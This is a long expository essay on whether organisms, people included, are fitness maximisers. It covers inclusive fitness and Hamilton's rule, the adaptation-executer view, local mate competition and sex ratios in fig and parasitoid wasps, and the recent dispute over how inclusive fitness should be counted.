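# Fitness maximisation as a model of human motivation and behaviour

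## What it means to call an organism a fitness maximiser

Natural selection makes heritable traits that help organisms reproduce more common from one generation to the next. Over many generations, the designs that reproduce best replace the rest. Because selection favours traits that leave more copies of the genes behind them, biologists often describe animals as fitness maximisers, meaning agents that behave in ways that leave as many descendants as their circumstances allow. Since the 1970s, a number of anthropologists and psychologists have described people in the same way.

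Economists can explain a lot by assuming that people maximise utility, and assuming that organisms maximise fitness might explain as much about every living thing. A wasp determining the sex of an egg and a couple considering a third child would both be solving the same problem. But "fitness maximiser" can mean that an organism wants descendants, that it acts as though it did, or merely that its ancestors were good at having them. Much of the dispute about evolution and human nature comes from people defending one of these claims with evidence for another.

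### Fitness, relatedness and inclusive fitness

An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring, and so of genes, to later generations. Because this contribution is expected rather than actual, bad luck does not lower fitness. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, she was still as fit as her sister.

An organism's genes can reach the next generation through its offspring or through other relatives who carry copies of them. A mother's child has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of any particular gene of hers, and so does her full sister. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, built a mathematical model on this observation, in which help to any relative counts towards an organism's fitness, weighted by how closely related they are.

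The weight is relatedness, written *r*: the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are copies of one's own through descent from a common ancestor. For full siblings the sum goes like this. At any one place in the genome, each sibling has one gene copy from the mother and one from the father. The chance that both siblings received the same one of the mother's two copies is a half, and likewise for the father's. So the siblings match on both copies a quarter of the time, on one copy half the time, and on neither a quarter of the time:

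$$r = \tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

Ordinary first cousins can match on at most one copy of a gene, and do so a quarter of the time, which gives *r* = 1/8. Relatedness differs from overall genetic similarity. Any two people have nearly all their DNA sequence in common, and *r* measures the extra matching that comes from recent shared ancestors.

Inclusive fitness is the effect of an individual's actions on its own offspring and those of its relatives, with effects on relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness (*r*). Hamilton calculates it by taking the offspring an individual raises, removing the effects of help or harm from others, and adding the individual's effects on others' offspring, each multiplied by *r*. If a bird raises four chicks, one of which survives only because her sister brought food, and she enables that sister to raise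 two chicks that would otherwise have died, her inclusive fitness is (4 − 1) + ½ × 2 = 4. People often miscalculate inclusive fitness by counting all the relatives' offspring, including those that would have survived anyway.

The odd bookkeeping has a point. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains, an individual is causally responsible for everything in its own inclusive fitness, and so could in principle control it|

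Inclusive fitness is the natural candidate for what an organism might be maximising. Hamilton worded this carefully, writing that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Researchers dispute whether selection maximises inclusive fitness, or any other quantity, outside simple models.

### Hamilton's rule

The model yields a condition for when selection favours helping. *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives the modern form: a trait spreads by natural selection if and only if

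$$rb - c > 0$$

where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper, both in expected offspring.

Suppose helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and gives the recipient three more. If the recipient is a full sibling, ½ × 3 − 1 = +0.5, and selection favours the help. If the recipient is a first cousin, ⅛ × 3 − 1 = −0.625, and selection works against it. For selection to favour the same sacrifice, a sibling must gain more than two offspring and a first cousin more than eight. Hamilton imagined a world in which genes strictly determine behaviour, and concluded that nobody there would die to save one person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins. The same arithmetic limits selfishness. In that world, siblings take resources from each other whenever the taker can use at least half of what the other loses.

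An animal doesn't need to recognise its relatives or calculate anything to behave as Hamilton's rule predicts. A bird that gives an alarm call takes a small extra risk and spares its neighbours a larger one. If those neighbours are often kin, the tendency to call can spread even if the birds have no concept of kinship. The rule describes changes in how common a trait is and doesn't specify what an animal with that trait thinks or feels.

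### The taste for sugar

People's taste for sweet things has both a proximate and an ultimate explanation. The proximate explanation describes how the behaviour comes about. Sugar activates receptors on the tongue, their signals reach the brain's reward circuits, and the eater wants more. The ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured that mechanism. For most of human history, sweet foods supplied scarce calories, and people who sought them out left more children. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, argue that understanding behaviour requires both. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that the term "ultimate cause" does not separate a trait's history from its function, and would drop it. For the taste for sugar, the history is a long series of ancestors eating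 fruit and honey, and the function is getting calories.

A researcher could also calculate how much effort a forager should spend on honey given what it yields, and compare the result with what foragers do, without studying taste or genetics. This approach relies on the phenotypic gambit, the working assumption that genetic detail will not stop a trait from reaching its optimum. The assumption is a gamble because nobody has checked the genetics, but it saves a lot of work if it holds.

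Sweetness is a proxy, something an organism pursues that was correlated with fitness in the past. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) uses saccharin to show how a proxy can stop tracking fitness. Saccharin tastes sweet, which once reliably signalled food value, but it has none. Cheap sugar is a less extreme example, since its calories are real but no longer scarce. Both are cases of mismatch, a difference between present conditions and those in which selection shaped a mechanism.

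### Three readings of one phrase

"People maximise fitness" can be any of the following claims.

- *Fitness as a motive*: the organism wants, consciously or not, to leave descendants.
- *Fitness as an as-if goal*: the organism behaves, where it now lives, as though it were choosing what maximises its fitness.
- *Fitness as a past cause*: the organism's mechanisms exist because they raised fitness in earlier environments.

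The taste for sugar is among the best evidence for the past-cause reading. It doesn't support the motive reading, because people can enjoy cake without thinking about grandchildren. Whether it supports the as-if reading depends on the eater's environment. A forager who finds honey twice a month and eats all she can behaves roughly as a fitness maximiser would, but someone with the same appetite who works beside a vending machine does not.

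Recent statements of the past-cause reading still, unhelpfully, use the language of maximising. *Extraordinary siblings*, a 2025 paper on kinship, takes as its first approximation that selection builds each organism to maximise its fitness "in its ancestral environments". Without that last phrase, a claim about history becomes a claim about present behaviour.

Evidence that a behaviour increases reproduction also does not show that the behaviour is an adaptation. Burning coal and irrigating fields have surely raised human reproduction, but Tooby and Cosmides deny that either is an adaptation, because selection never shaped a recurring design for doing it. They note that the human population grew from about five million to five billion over ten thousand years. This growth does not show that most human behaviour is well tuned to present conditions, because better food production and public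 health could account for perhaps all of it, even if most other mechanisms misfire. The number of children a person has reflects the combined effects of everything that person does, so it cannot by itself show which behaviours contributed.

Few people openly defend the motive reading. In 1988 the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson wrote that evolutionary psychology "is not a theory of motivation" and that nobody imagines fitness to be an overriding goal. They hold the past-cause reading instead. In *Evolutionary Psychological Perspective on Homicide*, Daly and Wilson (1999) expect people's basic sense of their own interests to show design for promoting fitness in ancestral environments.

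The philosopher David Buller thinks that evolutionary psychologists deny that people are motivated by a desire to reproduce, but in practice keep reintroducing that desire as an unconscious one. One of his examples comes from Daly and Wilson. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, a taboo forbids a woman to have sex from the time she discovers she is pregnant until she weans the child, and some young couples killed the infant to resume sex sooner. Daly and Wilson treated this as inconsistent with evolutionary theory. Buller replies that it looks paradoxical only to someone who assumes that the desire for sex serves a further desire to reproduce. If people want sex for its own sake, it is not puzzling that they pursue it even when doing so reduces their reproduction.

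In *Response to Buller*, Hagen concedes that it is an error to infer motives from evolutionary functions and that prominent evolutionists have made it. But he defends Daly and Wilson's puzzle: selection should have made the drive to care for a child stronger than the drive for sex, yet in this case the drive for sex prevailed. Buller seems right about the logic, but a question does seem to remain, as Hagen argues. That question is about the relative strength of two ordinary drives, and we can ask it without supposing that anyone wants descendants, even unconsciously.

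### Organisms as adaptation-executers

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) gives the best-known alternative to the view that organisms pursue fitness: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer runs mechanisms that selection shaped in the past, whether or not they raise fitness now. If a woman salts her eggs, someone who believes that organisms maximise fitness would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it met the body's needs when salt was hard to find.

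Most of the supporting argument is in their 1990 paper. An organism gets its genes at conception, so selection cannot have shaped those genes in response to anything the organism meets later. Except by luck, its behaviour can fit present conditions only where the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism producing the behaviour.

Organisms also cannot observe fitness when they act, because it is a long-run consequence. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a six-month-old infant whose body devotes 12% of its metabolic activity to immune function, rather than 14%. The difference may affect reproduction at age 42, but the infant has no way to detect that effect. Fitness is also relative to alternatives, and the infant cannot observe how it would have fared at 14%. The mechanism controlling such choices therefore has to rely on cues that were associated with fitness among the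 infant's ancestors.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups and later showed little sexual interest in one another. On their account, people have a mechanism against incest that treats close contact in early childhood as a sign of kinship. This sign was reliable among ancestral foragers, but in communal nurseries it marked unrelated children, who would have been suitable partners, as kin. For Tooby and Cosmides, the mechanism explains the avoidance whether it helps or harms anybody's reproduction now, so there is no need to look for a hidden advantage. A researcher committed to present fitness could still look for one, such as strangers being easier to deceive, and with enough ingenuity would find one.

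They also argue that an all-purpose fitness maximiser is impossible even in principle. Any decision rule needs cues, and what a cue predicts depends on the environment, as the kibbutz shows. Across all possible environments, any cue could go with any outcome, so a rule meant to work in every one of them could not rely on any cue and would end up choosing at random.

This argument is sound against a mechanism that is supposed to maximise fitness in every situation, but weaker against a less general one. The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Paul Turke had proposed that conscious planning, while not perfectly general, is general enough to keep modern behaviour close to the fitness optimum. Tooby and Cosmides answer that planning needs goals, and that the goals people plan for are the old cues: sweetness, sexual arousal, relief from pain. People plan to buy erotica as readily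 as they plan to find a mate. This is a good empirical point about what people tend to want, but it does not show that nobody could want anything else. The 1992 chapter therefore overreaches when it calls a goal such as having as many offspring as possible "probably impossible" to build into any computational system. A person can adopt that goal and use what she knows about the world to plan for it, badly or well. The argument does support the claim that selection did not give people a way to perceive fitness directly.

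A typical chess program scores positions and picks moves that raise the score, but the taste for sugar includes no measure of descendants. This difference answers the possible objection that executing adaptations could simply be how an organism maximises fitness, just as a chess program executes instructions and its opponents do well to treat it as trying to win. Describing an organism as a fitness maximiser and describing it as executing adaptations lead to much the same predictions in surroundings like the ancestral ones, where an observer may as well use the simpler description, but to different predictions when the surroundings change.

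### Two research traditions and a rival model

*Synthesis in the Human Evolutionary Behavioural Sciences* (Sear, Lawson and Dickins, 2007) calls the division between maximisers and executers the core difference between two traditions in the study of human behaviour. Human behavioural ecology tests whether people's behaviour is close to the fitness optimum for their circumstances. It borrows its models from the study of animals, takes the phenotypic gambit, and usually counts children or grandchildren as a proxy for long-term fitness. Evolutionary psychology looks for mental mechanisms shaped by ancestral conditions. Its dominant school, which grew up around Tooby and Cosmides in Santa Barbara, expects these mechanisms to be specialised and common to the whole species. In the terms used above, behavioural ecologists work with the as-if reading and evolutionary psychologists with the past-cause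 reading. Neither tradition needs the motive reading, and the two differ less than some of their exchanges suggest.

A different kind of rival model treats the organism as a predictor of its surroundings and leaves fitness out of the description of behaviour. In this model, the organism learns and acts to keep its prediction error (the difference between the input it expects and the input it gets) small. Proponents of the most ambitious version, which centres on a quantity called free energy, apply this one principle to perception, movement and motivation.

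### How a false model can be useful

A reductive model replaces many causes with a single quantity, and it can be useful without being literally true. Tooby and Cosmides want biologists to abandon the fitness maximiser as a factual description, but they accept that it can guide thinking and experiment so long as people remember that it is a metaphor.

In foraging theory, the marginal value theorem states that an animal feeding in a patch, such as a berry bush, should move on when its rate of gain there has fallen to the average for the environment, counting travel time. Researchers can use the theorem to decide what to measure without supposing that the animal has proved it. The theorem also raises the question of how an animal could know the average rate. Biologists who took up that question looked for the mechanisms involved, which a list of facts about berries would not have prompted them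 to do.

The danger is that a fitness story is always available afterwards. If people avoid those they grew up with, avoidance must pay; if they had sought them out, that would have paid too. A model that can absorb either result has predicted neither. So it makes sense to put the same questions to every case in which someone credits an organism with maximising fitness:

1. What did the model predict before anyone had the result?
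2. What did researchers find?
3. Does a rival explanation do better on the same evidence?
4. Which of the three readings does the result affect?

LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, an entry on an online forum's reference site, gives a prediction for the as-if reading that people whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients should start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Some appetites do shift with the body's needs, but people on rich diets still like cheeseburgers. The adaptation-executer account explains this better, because a mechanism tuned to scarce calories would behave this way. It also explains why people buy saccharin. The result counts against the as-if reading for modern eaters but does not affect the past-cause reading.

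## Sex ratios in parasitic wasps

Parasitic wasps are the best case for the as-if reading. A mother wasp controls the sex of each egg as she lays it, by fertilising it to produce a daughter or leaving it unfertilised to produce a son. Biologists can calculate the share of sons that would maximise her fitness and compare it with the share she actually produces. Few behaviours allow such a direct comparison, because biologists can relate the sex of her offspring to her number of grandchildren without using a proxy for fitness such as calories.

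Most of the evidence comes from parasitoid wasps and pollinating fig wasps. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in or on other insects, which the larvae eat. Pollinating fig wasps crawl inside a fig and lay their eggs in its flowers, one per flower.

### Fisher's argument for equal investment

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why most species produce about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females, who together have 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average six offspring and females three. Parents who produce extra sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and any inherited tendency to produce sons will spread until males are no longer scarce. If females are scarce, a tendency to produce daughters will spread instead.

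Strictly, the argument is about how much parents invest in each sex rather than how many of each they produce, as *Sex allocation in co-operatively breeding birds* stresses. If raising a son takes twice as much food as raising a daughter, the population settles at one son for every two daughters, with half the food going to each sex. The species could usually grow faster with fewer males, so this balance is not the best one for the species. It arises because the best allocation for each parent depends on what other parents are doing.

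### Hamilton's formula for brothers who compete

Fisher's argument depends on sons competing for mates with males from the whole population. In many small wasps they compete mostly with their brothers, because the young mate where they hatched and only the females then leave. Hamilton called this local mate competition and worked out its consequences in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967). He took the phenotypic gambit and asked only what proportion of sons no other proportion could beat.

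Suppose *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one patch. All of them but one make a share *x* of their eggs sons, and the remaining mother makes a share *y*. Her success, per egg, is the number of mated females that carry her genes, whether as her daughters or as mates of her sons. Her daughters contribute 1 − *y*. Her sons make up a fraction *y*/(*y* + (*n* − 1)*x*) of the males in the patch, and on average they get that fraction of the matings with all the females there:

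$$W = (1-y) + \frac{y}{y+(n-1)x}\,\bigl[n-y-(n-1)x\bigr] = 1 - 2y + \frac{ny}{y+(n-1)x}$$

Her best share of sons is the one at which a small change in *y* makes no difference to *W*:

$$\frac{dW}{dy} = -2 + \frac{n(n-1)x}{\bigl(y+(n-1)x\bigr)^2} = 0$$

A share is stable if a mother surrounded by others who use it can do no better than use it herself. Setting *y* = *x* gives

$$x^* = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

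Wasps need a correction. A son has no father and one set of chromosomes, while a daughter has two sets. When brothers mate with sisters, inbreeding makes daughters more closely related to their mothers but leaves the relatedness of sons unchanged, so daughters become a slightly better investment. If every patch has *n* mothers, the favoured share of sons becomes

$$x^* = \frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{n(4n-1)}$$

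which is the earlier result multiplied by (4*n* − 2)/(4*n* − 1).

| Mothers in the patch | Favoured share of sons, uncorrected | Favoured share of sons, wasps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With many mothers, the patch resembles a whole population and the predicted sex ratio approaches Fisher's. With one mother, the formula gives zero sons because it assumes that every daughter will find a mate. Hamilton read this as "just enough sons to mate with all her daughters". That number depends on the species, so the formula gives no exact prediction for a lone mother.

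### Werren's and Herre's tests

In 1980, John Werren experimented on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae. When a wasp had a pupa to herself, about 9% of her offspring were sons. Werren then let another wasp lay on the same pupa and used a genetic marker to tell the broods apart.

The latecomer's best share of sons depends on how many eggs she adds. The brood already there has about ten daughters per son, so an extra son can expect roughly ten mates, while an extra daughter adds only one female. A latecomer who adds just a few eggs should therefore make them all sons. If she adds more, her sons start to compete with each other, and her best share falls to about a fifth when the two clutches are equal, by the calculation above. Latecomers roughly followed this pattern, laying mostly sons in small clutches and mostly daughters in large ones, though individual broods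 scattered widely around the predicted curve. In 1983 Werren reported that the share of sons rose with the number of females laying together.

The biologist Edward Allen Herre tested the formula on wild fig wasps in Panama. A mother fig wasp usually dies inside the fig she lays in, so Herre could open a fig shortly before the young emerged and count the dead mothers, then the sons and daughters. His 1985 study tested the effect of inbreeding separately from the number of mothers. For a fig with two mothers, his version of the formula predicted 25% sons in a species that never inbreeds and about 18% in a heavily inbred one. As predicted, the more inbred species had a smaller proportion of sons for the same number of mothers.

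Later data support the direction of these effects better than the exact values. *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) brings together 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons was lower with two mothers than with one in only two of the 33 data sets that covered both. But figs with several mothers tended to have fewer sons than predicted. The average shortfall was 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three, against predictions of roughly 20% and 30% sons. Mothers on their own averaged 12% sons, which is probably more than they need for mating, although sons also have to chew the tunnel through which their sisters leave the fig. In one species, a single male completes the tunnel 63% of the time and four males 89%.

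Some of the shortfall may come from miscounting the mothers. Molbo, Machado and colleagues (2003), in *Cryptic species of fig-pollinating wasps*, used genetic markers to work out which wasps had produced the young in 46 figs that each contained several dead mothers. More than one mother had left offspring in only ten of the figs, and in half of those ten the mothers belonged to different species that nobody had previously told apart. Using the true number of mothers brought the sex ratios significantly closer to prediction. Molbo and colleagues took this as support for the precision of the theory, which seems too generous. Most of the reclassified broods had a single mother, and the expected value for such broods was the average from 75 other figs, 8.3% sons. These broods therefore matched an observed average rather than a figure derived from Hamilton's model. Only about five figs were left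 in which mothers of the same species had competed.

Other corrections can reduce or increase the shortfall in sons. In one species, 23% of male larvae die but less than 7% of females do, so counts of adult wasps underestimate the proportion of sons laid. In another species, more females die. In many species, some mothers leave the fig after laying, so counts of bodies miss them. Including these mothers increases the shortfall, because the formula predicts a higher proportion of sons when more mothers lay in the same fig.

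A mother loses little fitness if her sex ratio is slightly off. Greeff and Kjellberg give the example of a fig with two mothers, where the best clutch of 210 eggs has 45 sons. Anything from 42 to 48 sons gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. Getting the broad bias towards daughters right matters far more. A lone mother who lays 10% sons has 90 daughters per hundred eggs, so she is 80% fitter than one who lays equal numbers of each sex and has only 50.

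### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

In *Optimality, plasticity and selective regime in fig wasp sex ratios*, Herre (1987) compared broods of one and two mothers across thirteen species that differ in how often mothers share a fig. According to a summary in Pentz's (2020) master's thesis, sex ratios generally deviated most from the optimum when a species seldom encountered the number of mothers in question. Species whose mothers nearly always lay alone changed their sex ratio little when mothers shared a fig, while species that often encountered both situations changed it most.

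This is what we would expect if selection had tuned a mechanism case by case. Suppose a mutation improves a mother's success by 1% when she shares a fig. If mothers share half the time, the mutation raises average fitness by 0.5%, but if they share one time in fifty, it raises it by 0.02%. An agent that worked out the best sex ratio afresh in each fig would have no such reason to do worse in situations its species rarely meets. Wasps behave like fitness maximisers mainly in the circumstances their ancestors often faced, so Herre's comparison helps to distinguish the as-if reading from the past-cause reading, which most tests of sex ratios cannot do.

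Herre, Machado and West (2001), in *Selective Regime and Fig Wasp Sex Ratios*, extended the comparison to fifteen species and found the same pattern. They also found that individual mothers varied least in the situations their species met most often. Averages for rare situations come from small samples and so stray further from the true value by chance, but small samples would not make individual mothers more variable. Closely related species were no more alike than distant ones, which suggests that sex ratios evolve quickly.

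The hidden species weaken the evidence. Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, point out that *Pegoscapus gemellus*, one of the wasps in Herre's comparison, is really two species. They argue that its apparently skilful response to the presence of other wasps may have been a mistaken response to wasps of the other species. That removes one species from a comparison of thirteen, but Molbo and colleagues found hidden species in half of the eight kinds of fig they surveyed, so others may be affected too. The pattern still seems more likely than not to be real, though Herre's original data points are worth rechecking genetically.

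### The cues a wasp uses

A mother fig wasp can get close to the favoured sex ratio without knowing how many other mothers share her fig. In the species that biologists have studied closely, she lays most of her sons first and then mostly daughters. If the mothers use up the flowers before she finishes, the eggs she fails to lay would mostly have been daughters, so her proportion of sons rises.

A wasp that carries 200 eggs might lay 20 sons followed by 180 daughters, so that alone in a fig she produces 10% sons. If a rival takes half the flowers and she stops at 100 eggs, she produces 20% sons, very near the 21% in the table. The proportion rises only because she runs out of flowers before she has laid all her daughters. With five mothers in the fig, she would lay 40 eggs, half of them sons, whereas the formula gives 38%, and with ten mothers she would lay only sons.

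Real wasps overshoot in this way. Hamilton's formula never gives more than half sons, yet fig wasps produce mostly sons when unnaturally many mothers enter a fig. Pentz describes a study of *Pegoscapus tonduzi* in which figs with five or more mothers contained almost only males. Running out of flowers explains this better than a calculation of the optimum does.

About half the species studied also lay more sons when other females are present. In *Blastophaga nipponica*, researchers paired a normal female with one whose eggs they had sterilised by radiation. The normal female laid extra sons if the other entered within half an hour of her, but not if the other entered four hours later. Greeff and Newman (2010), in *Optimal sex allocation in a fig wasp*, found a species in which a mother's sex ratio depended on both her own clutch size and her rival's. Large clutches still had too few sons,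 which typically reduced fitness by about 1%. *Nasonia* females respond mainly to eggs that others have already laid, and less to the other females themselves.

These cues work because, for a mother wasp's ancestors, scarce flowers and the presence of other wasps usually meant that their sons would face rivals from other families. None of the cues measures fitness, and the mother dies before she has any grandchildren.

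Greeff, Mnguni and Warren broke that link in an experiment in South Africa's Kruger National Park. They put single females of *Ceratosolen arabicus* into figs, either alone or half an hour after a female of another species. Males of another species do not compete for her daughters, so her best share of sons should be the same as when she is alone. The results came from 20 clutches:

| Company in the fig | Average sons | Average daughters | Share of sons |
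|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 216 | 0.10 |
| *Sycophaga sycomori*, a distant relative | 30 | 163 | 0.16 |
| *Ceratosolen galili*, a closer relative | 42 | 134 | 0.25 |

Losing flowers to a competitor explains much of the fall in daughters, but *C. galili* also caused an increase in sons. Assuming that females laying alone produced the optimal sex ratio, Greeff and colleagues estimated that the wrong ratio reduced fitness by 5% with *S. sycomori* and 12% with *C. galili*. Although the sample is small, *C. galili* had a large effect.

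The experiment also shows that a species can encounter a situation often without evolving a good response to it. *C. arabicus* shares about 15% of its figs with *C. galili*, and has done so for at least 750 generations. Greeff and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is too simple for a female to respond differently to her own species and to *C. galili*, perhaps because females lose much of their antennae on the way into the fig. If so, selection can only favour the response that works best on average across all the figs a female might enter.

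### Whether anyone can test an optimality model

In *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, Pierce and Ollason (1987) object that nobody can test whether an animal behaves optimally. A biologist has to decide what the behaviour is for, which options the animal has, and which features of its surroundings matter. If the animal then misses the predicted optimum, the biologist can revise any of these. They argue that some function will always fit, so a fit is not evidence that the animal behaves optimally.

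Pierce and Ollason's example is a study of great tits, which stayed in each patch of food longer than the marginal value theorem predicted. The researcher revised the prediction to allow for a difference in energy use between searching and travelling, found that it now fitted, and concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason argue that he should have measured the energy used. In a reply published with their paper, the biologists Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel accused them of attacking a straw man but conceded some of the more practical complaints, and the one about measurement seems fair.

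Hamilton's formula is much less exposed to this criticism. The quantity to maximise follows from how genes pass to grandchildren, so nobody picked it after seeing the broods. Once a researcher knows the number of mothers and the degree of inbreeding, the formula has nothing left to adjust. Researchers can also test it by changing the number of mothers. If lone mothers had produced 40% sons, or if the proportion had stayed the same as mothers were added, the formula would have failed as an account of these wasps. When Molbo and colleagues suspected that counts of bodies were misleading, they checked with genetic markers, as Pierce and Ollason would have wanted.

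The objection still has some force for small deviations. Greeff and Kjellberg list eleven explanations that researchers have considered for the missing sons, from fights between mothers to unnoticed species, and with so many available, one will usually fit. Herre, Machado and West themselves ask whether they are using the wasps to test the theory or the reverse. The biologist Steven Orzack has also pressed the problem of relying on averages. The formula applies to each mother, but a group can average the predicted share of sons even when few of its mothers produce it. As of 2022, no study of fig wasps had measured whether the differences between mothers are heritable.

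Pierce and Ollason also complain that researchers test predictions that other models share. For example, the proportion of sons would also rise with the number of mothers if each wasp laid sons first and then ran out of flowers. This sons-first model does not explain why *B. nipponica* lays extra sons beside a sterilised female, or why lone mothers lay so few sons. Local mate competition remains the best available explanation for the strong bias towards daughters.

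## Sterile workers and helpers: what quantity selection maximises

Termite workers never breed. In some of the higher termites, a colony can have over a million workers, all raising the offspring of a queen who does little but lay eggs. Biologists can measure a mother wasp's reproductive success by the number of her grandchildren, but a sterile worker has none, however well it works. If workers behave as though they were maximising something, that quantity must include other individuals' offspring.

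Inclusive fitness is the usual candidate for the quantity that selection maximises. Hamilton's rule explains how a tendency to help relatives can spread, but it doesn't settle the heated dispute over whether each individual maximises its inclusive fitness. In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson questioned the value of the whole theory. Wilson had once been a leading supporter of its explanation of sterile castes, and 137 biologists signed one of the replies (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). A narrower dispute is more relevant here, between biologists who agree that relatedness matters but disagree about which offspring belong in an individual's total.

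### Why Hamilton subtracts the help an individual receives

Hamilton's calculation excludes the help an individual receives. This is its oddest step, since a chick raised with a neighbour's help carries its mother's genes just as any other chick does. Hamilton excluded that help because a gene for helping relatives tends to be present in both the helper and the helped.

Suppose everyone has two offspring, and then a rare gene appears that makes each carrier give up one so that its full siblings have 1.5 more between them. Each of those siblings has a one-half chance of carrying the gene too, so carriers gain an average of 0.75 offspring from their siblings' help. A carrier therefore has an average of 2 − 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 offspring, which is below the population average of two, so the gene dies out.

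Hamilton's method gives the right answer. It leaves out the 0.75 that the carrier receives and adds half of the 1.5 that it gives, for a total of 1.75. Someone who doesn't strip out the 0.75 gets 2 − 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5 and wrongly expects the gene to spread. This counts the same extra offspring twice, once for the individual that has them and once for the sibling that made them possible, but counts the cost only once. In general, double counting makes help between full siblings seem worthwhile whenever *b* > *c*, when the true condition is ½*b* > *c*.

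The same mistake is easy to make with real animals. In some species, young adults delay breeding to help raise others' young, and later have helpers of their own. Wild and West (2026) point out in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this later help should be credited to the later helpers, and that crediting it to the original helper as well exaggerates the advantage of helping.

### A breeder that cannot breed alone

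Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, argue that stripping fails when neither party could have produced the offspring alone. They imagine a species that needs exactly one breeder and one helper to reproduce. One member of the pair chooses its role, the other has to take the remaining role, and together they produce two offspring.

| Way of counting | Chooser breeds | Chooser helps | Prediction |
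|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's definition, read literally | 0 | 2*r* | Help |
| Folk inclusive fitness | 2 | 2*r* | Breed |

If the chooser breeds, both offspring depend on the partner's help, so a literal reading of Hamilton excludes them and leaves the chooser with an inclusive fitness of zero. If it helps instead, it gets credit for two offspring of a relative. This implies that any chooser related to its partner should prefer to help. That is wrong, because with a full sibling as partner, breeding passes on twice as many copies of the chooser's genes as helping does.

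Fromhage and Jennions trace the failure to an assumption in Hamilton's model that effects are additive, meaning that the effect of one animal's act does not depend on what the other does. Under that assumption, each extra offspring can be attributed to a single act, but in the obligate pair each one depends on two. They add that an animal can turn help into offspring only by doing something itself, such as putting resources into its gonads, so in nature no offspring is due entirely to the helper.

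Fromhage and Jennions' alternative, folk inclusive fitness, counts all of an individual's own offspring, helped or not, plus its effects on relatives' offspring weighted by relatedness. The name reflects how often textbooks mistakenly define inclusive fitness this way. Fromhage and Jennions would rather adopt this definition in the theory than correct the textbooks.

They avoid double counting by asking what would happen if only one individual behaved differently. In the sibling example, a carrier that helps has a folk inclusive fitness of 2.5. If it stopped helping while its siblings kept helping, its total would be 2 + 0.75 = 2.75. Helping therefore lowers its total by 0.25, which is the correct answer.

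### Wild and West's reply

In a paper published in November 2026, Wild and West reply that Fromhage and Jennions strip out too much. They make the following argument about the obligate pair.

1. Stripping should remove only social effects that are peculiar to an individual's own surroundings, which usually arise because its relatives carry the same unusual gene. Effects that everyone in the population can expect stay in.
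2. Let *z* be the average probability that a chooser helps. Choosers breed the rest of the time and have two offspring when they do, so the baseline is 2(1 − *z*). This baseline includes offspring that needed a partner's help.
3. Now let one chooser raise its probability of helping by a small amount Δ*z*. It loses 2Δ*z* offspring and its partner gains 2Δ*z*, which is worth 2*r*Δ*z* to the chooser.
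4. The chooser's inclusive fitness is therefore

$$W = 2(1-z) + (-2 + 2r)\,\Delta z$$

5. Unless the two are clones, *r* is less than 1 and the bracket is negative. The chooser does best to breed, as common sense suggests.

Wild and West's best evidence for the first step is that biologists have always worked this way. Hamilton's sex ratios depend on how many rival sons the neighbours produce, so nobody could calculate them after removing every effect of the neighbours. Hamilton's wording supports them less, because he describes the fitness an individual would have "if not exposed to any of the harms or benefits" of its social environment, which reads more like the version that Fromhage and Jennions attack. Wild and West seem right about the theory biologists use, but it is less clear that they are right about Hamilton's wording.

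Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues had added two more puzzles in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* (2024). In one, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane can save only one of his two drowning children, and he had the second with other people's help. Stripping out the offspring due to that help seems to make the second child worthless to him. Wild and West reply that the help has already been given and is part of the baseline. Whichever child he saves, one lives and one dies, so inclusive fitness gives him no reason to prefer the first.

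The other puzzle is that a termite queen cannot reproduce without workers, so stripping out the offspring that depend on their help seems to leave her with an inclusive fitness of zero. Selection would then never favour becoming a queen. Wild and West imagine a queen and a worker swapping roles in a colony that produces *f* offspring. The queen would lose *f* and gain *rf*, while the worker would gain *f* and lose *rf*. With *r* = ½, breeding is worth twice as much as helping. They estimate that with *N* workers a queen's inclusive fitness is about *N* times a worker's, so in a colony of over a million, a worker's is less than 0.0001% of hers.

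That explains why being a queen is advantageous, but it also limits the sense in which a worker maximises anything. By the same calculation, the worker would gain by swapping places with the queen, so at most it makes the best of the options open to a worker.

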